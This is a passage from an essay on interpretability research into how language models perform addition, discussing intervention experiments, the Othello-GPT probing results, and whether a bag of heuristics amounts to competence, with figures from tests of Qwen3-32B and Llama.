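Sasaki and colleagues tried to change the models' preferences as well as predict them. They trained a method to find the part of the model's state that corresponds to a chosen variable, replaced that part with the one from another question, and checked whether the answer changed as the variable predicted. They tested one pair of variables, the difference between the numerals and the difference between the units, against three alternatives, including the two quantities converted to a shared scale. The two differences worked best at every layer they reported, and the ranking held across several models and unit systems. The alternatives also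 did better than chance, so the state contains some information about the converted quantities too. Sasaki and colleagues state that neither their methods nor their findings "uniquely identify the computational mechanism". They offer the heuristics as a simpler, high-level description of what the model does.

Choosing the best of four candidate mechanisms is also an argument by exclusion, and it has the same weakness if the true mechanism isn't among the four. The comparison is still useful because each candidate implies which answers should change, and those predictions could have been wrong. Internal evidence can rule out particular mechanisms much more convincingly than a search of the training text can rule out recall, but it is weaker evidence that the remaining mechanism is the only one that fits.

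In arithmetic, more than one description often fits. A neuron that is active when the sum ends in 5 can be described as a remainder rule by itself, or as part of a dial together with its neighbours. Both descriptions can be true because the first is about what makes the neuron active and the second is about what the group represents.

Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, is a parallel case. It learned to continue games with legal moves, even after openings left out of its training. Beckmann and Queloz take it as an example of a model that tracks the state of the world. Researchers found the board position in its internal state, and when they changed that state, the network produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. Nikankin and colleagues cite another analysis, which found that the network predicts legal moves with many heuristics.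 The two accounts give very different pictures of the network but don't conflict, because it could be using those heuristics to work out what is on each square.

Othello-GPT also shows how much researchers' findings depend on the categories they look for. The first team looked for black and white discs with simple probes, which had high error rates, so the network seemed to represent the board only in a complicated form. Nanda and colleagues then searched the same network for "mine" and "yours", relative to the player about to move, and simple probes could read nearly every square. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their five types of heuristic are likewise limited to patterns that people recognise, so a tidier structure in Llama could have gone unnoticed.

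The evidence is also limited in scope. Most of the detailed results concern sums with short answers in a handful of models, including GPT-J (2021) and Llama 3 8B (2024), which both read whole numbers as single tokens. Many of the analyses used only problems that the model had solved, which makes it hard to learn why it fails on others. Larger or newer models may have more precise versions of the same pieces, or may add in some other way. Exclusion arguments still apply to any model whose answers we can see, which is one reason people continue to use them.

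### Can a bag of heuristics amount to knowing how to add?

Suppose researchers agreed completely on what happens inside Llama or Haiku. They could still disagree about whether it counts as the ability to add.

Millière and Rathkopf warn against "mechanistic chauvinism", the mistake of rejecting a method just because people don't use it. They argue that a model that learned a general algorithm for addition different from ours would be competent, and could even outperform people. They judge a strategy by whether it is robust and general. For this reason they deny that a giant table of memorised sums is competence, since it couldn't be applied flexibly to new cases.

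Partial rules fall between Millière and Rathkopf's two examples. Haiku's method is flexible in that its pieces work for sums it has presumably never seen, and it reuses them to predict a journal's year. How general the method is depends on the range of numbers considered. Millière and Rathkopf define competence as the capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. Haiku meets the standard if it is two-digit sums, but two-digit results can't show that any model meets the standard of addition as mathematicians define it.

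Beckmann and Queloz reach a similar position by a different route. They reject both the picture of language models as versions of Block's machine and the idea that finding one sophisticated mechanism makes a whole model sophisticated. They place heuristics based on shallow correlations in the lower part of their hierarchy, where they see no understanding. They expect such heuristics to survive alongside better mechanisms, and they note that this affects how far we can trust a model's answers. A model might use a reliable method for one sum and a crude one for the next, and the wording of its answers would not show which it had used.

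But Haiku's pieces don't fit neatly on that hierarchy. A number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5, which is a fact about numbers, not a correlation that happens to hold in the training text. The rough-size path is closer to what Beckmann and Queloz have in mind, because it is fuzzy and sometimes lands on the wrong side of a boundary. An exact partial rule can be part of real knowledge of addition, as it is for a pupil. The doubt is whether all the pieces still work together on numbers beyond those the model learned from.

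Barman and colleagues think models lack this wider grasp. They think knowing a rule requires abstraction, which means replacing particular values with variables, and recursion, which means applying a step repeatedly to its own result. They tested abstraction with pairs of word problems. In one, Janet produces 16 eggs a day, eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The model had to write the general formula $(a-b-c)d$ and then use it for a laboratory that makes 347 ceramic blanks, keeps back 89 and 53, and sells the rest for $17 each, for a total of $3,485.

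Qwen3-32B wrote the correct formula for 191 of the 214 problems. It solved 181 of those 191 with ordinary numbers, but only 90 with the hardest set of numbers. Llama 3.1 70B solved 2.3% of all the problems when it had to apply its own formula to the hardest numbers. Barman and colleagues read these results as a failure to apply a rule to new values. Since Qwen3-32B's formula was correct in all 191 cases, much of its difficulty must have been in the arithmetic or in copying the numbers into the formula.

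Under Millière and Rathkopf's distinction, the verdict on Qwen depends on which ability we judge. Qwen can identify which operations most of the problems need, and its weak arithmetic is an outside cause of failure that doesn't count against that ability. If we judge its arithmetic, the failure is in the ability itself.

The critics' case is strongest for long sums. People who can add only short numbers in their heads can add longer ones on paper, because they know a procedure. Qwen3-32B could write out its working, and Barman and colleagues also gave it the procedure. It still got most of the 35-digit sums wrong, and most of its correct answers to five-digit sums didn't come from following the steps. The critics' case is much weaker for short sums. A method that gets every two-digit sum right by combining parts that also work in new settings is hard to dismiss as recall, and its failure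 on longer sums doesn't make its answers to short ones any less computed.
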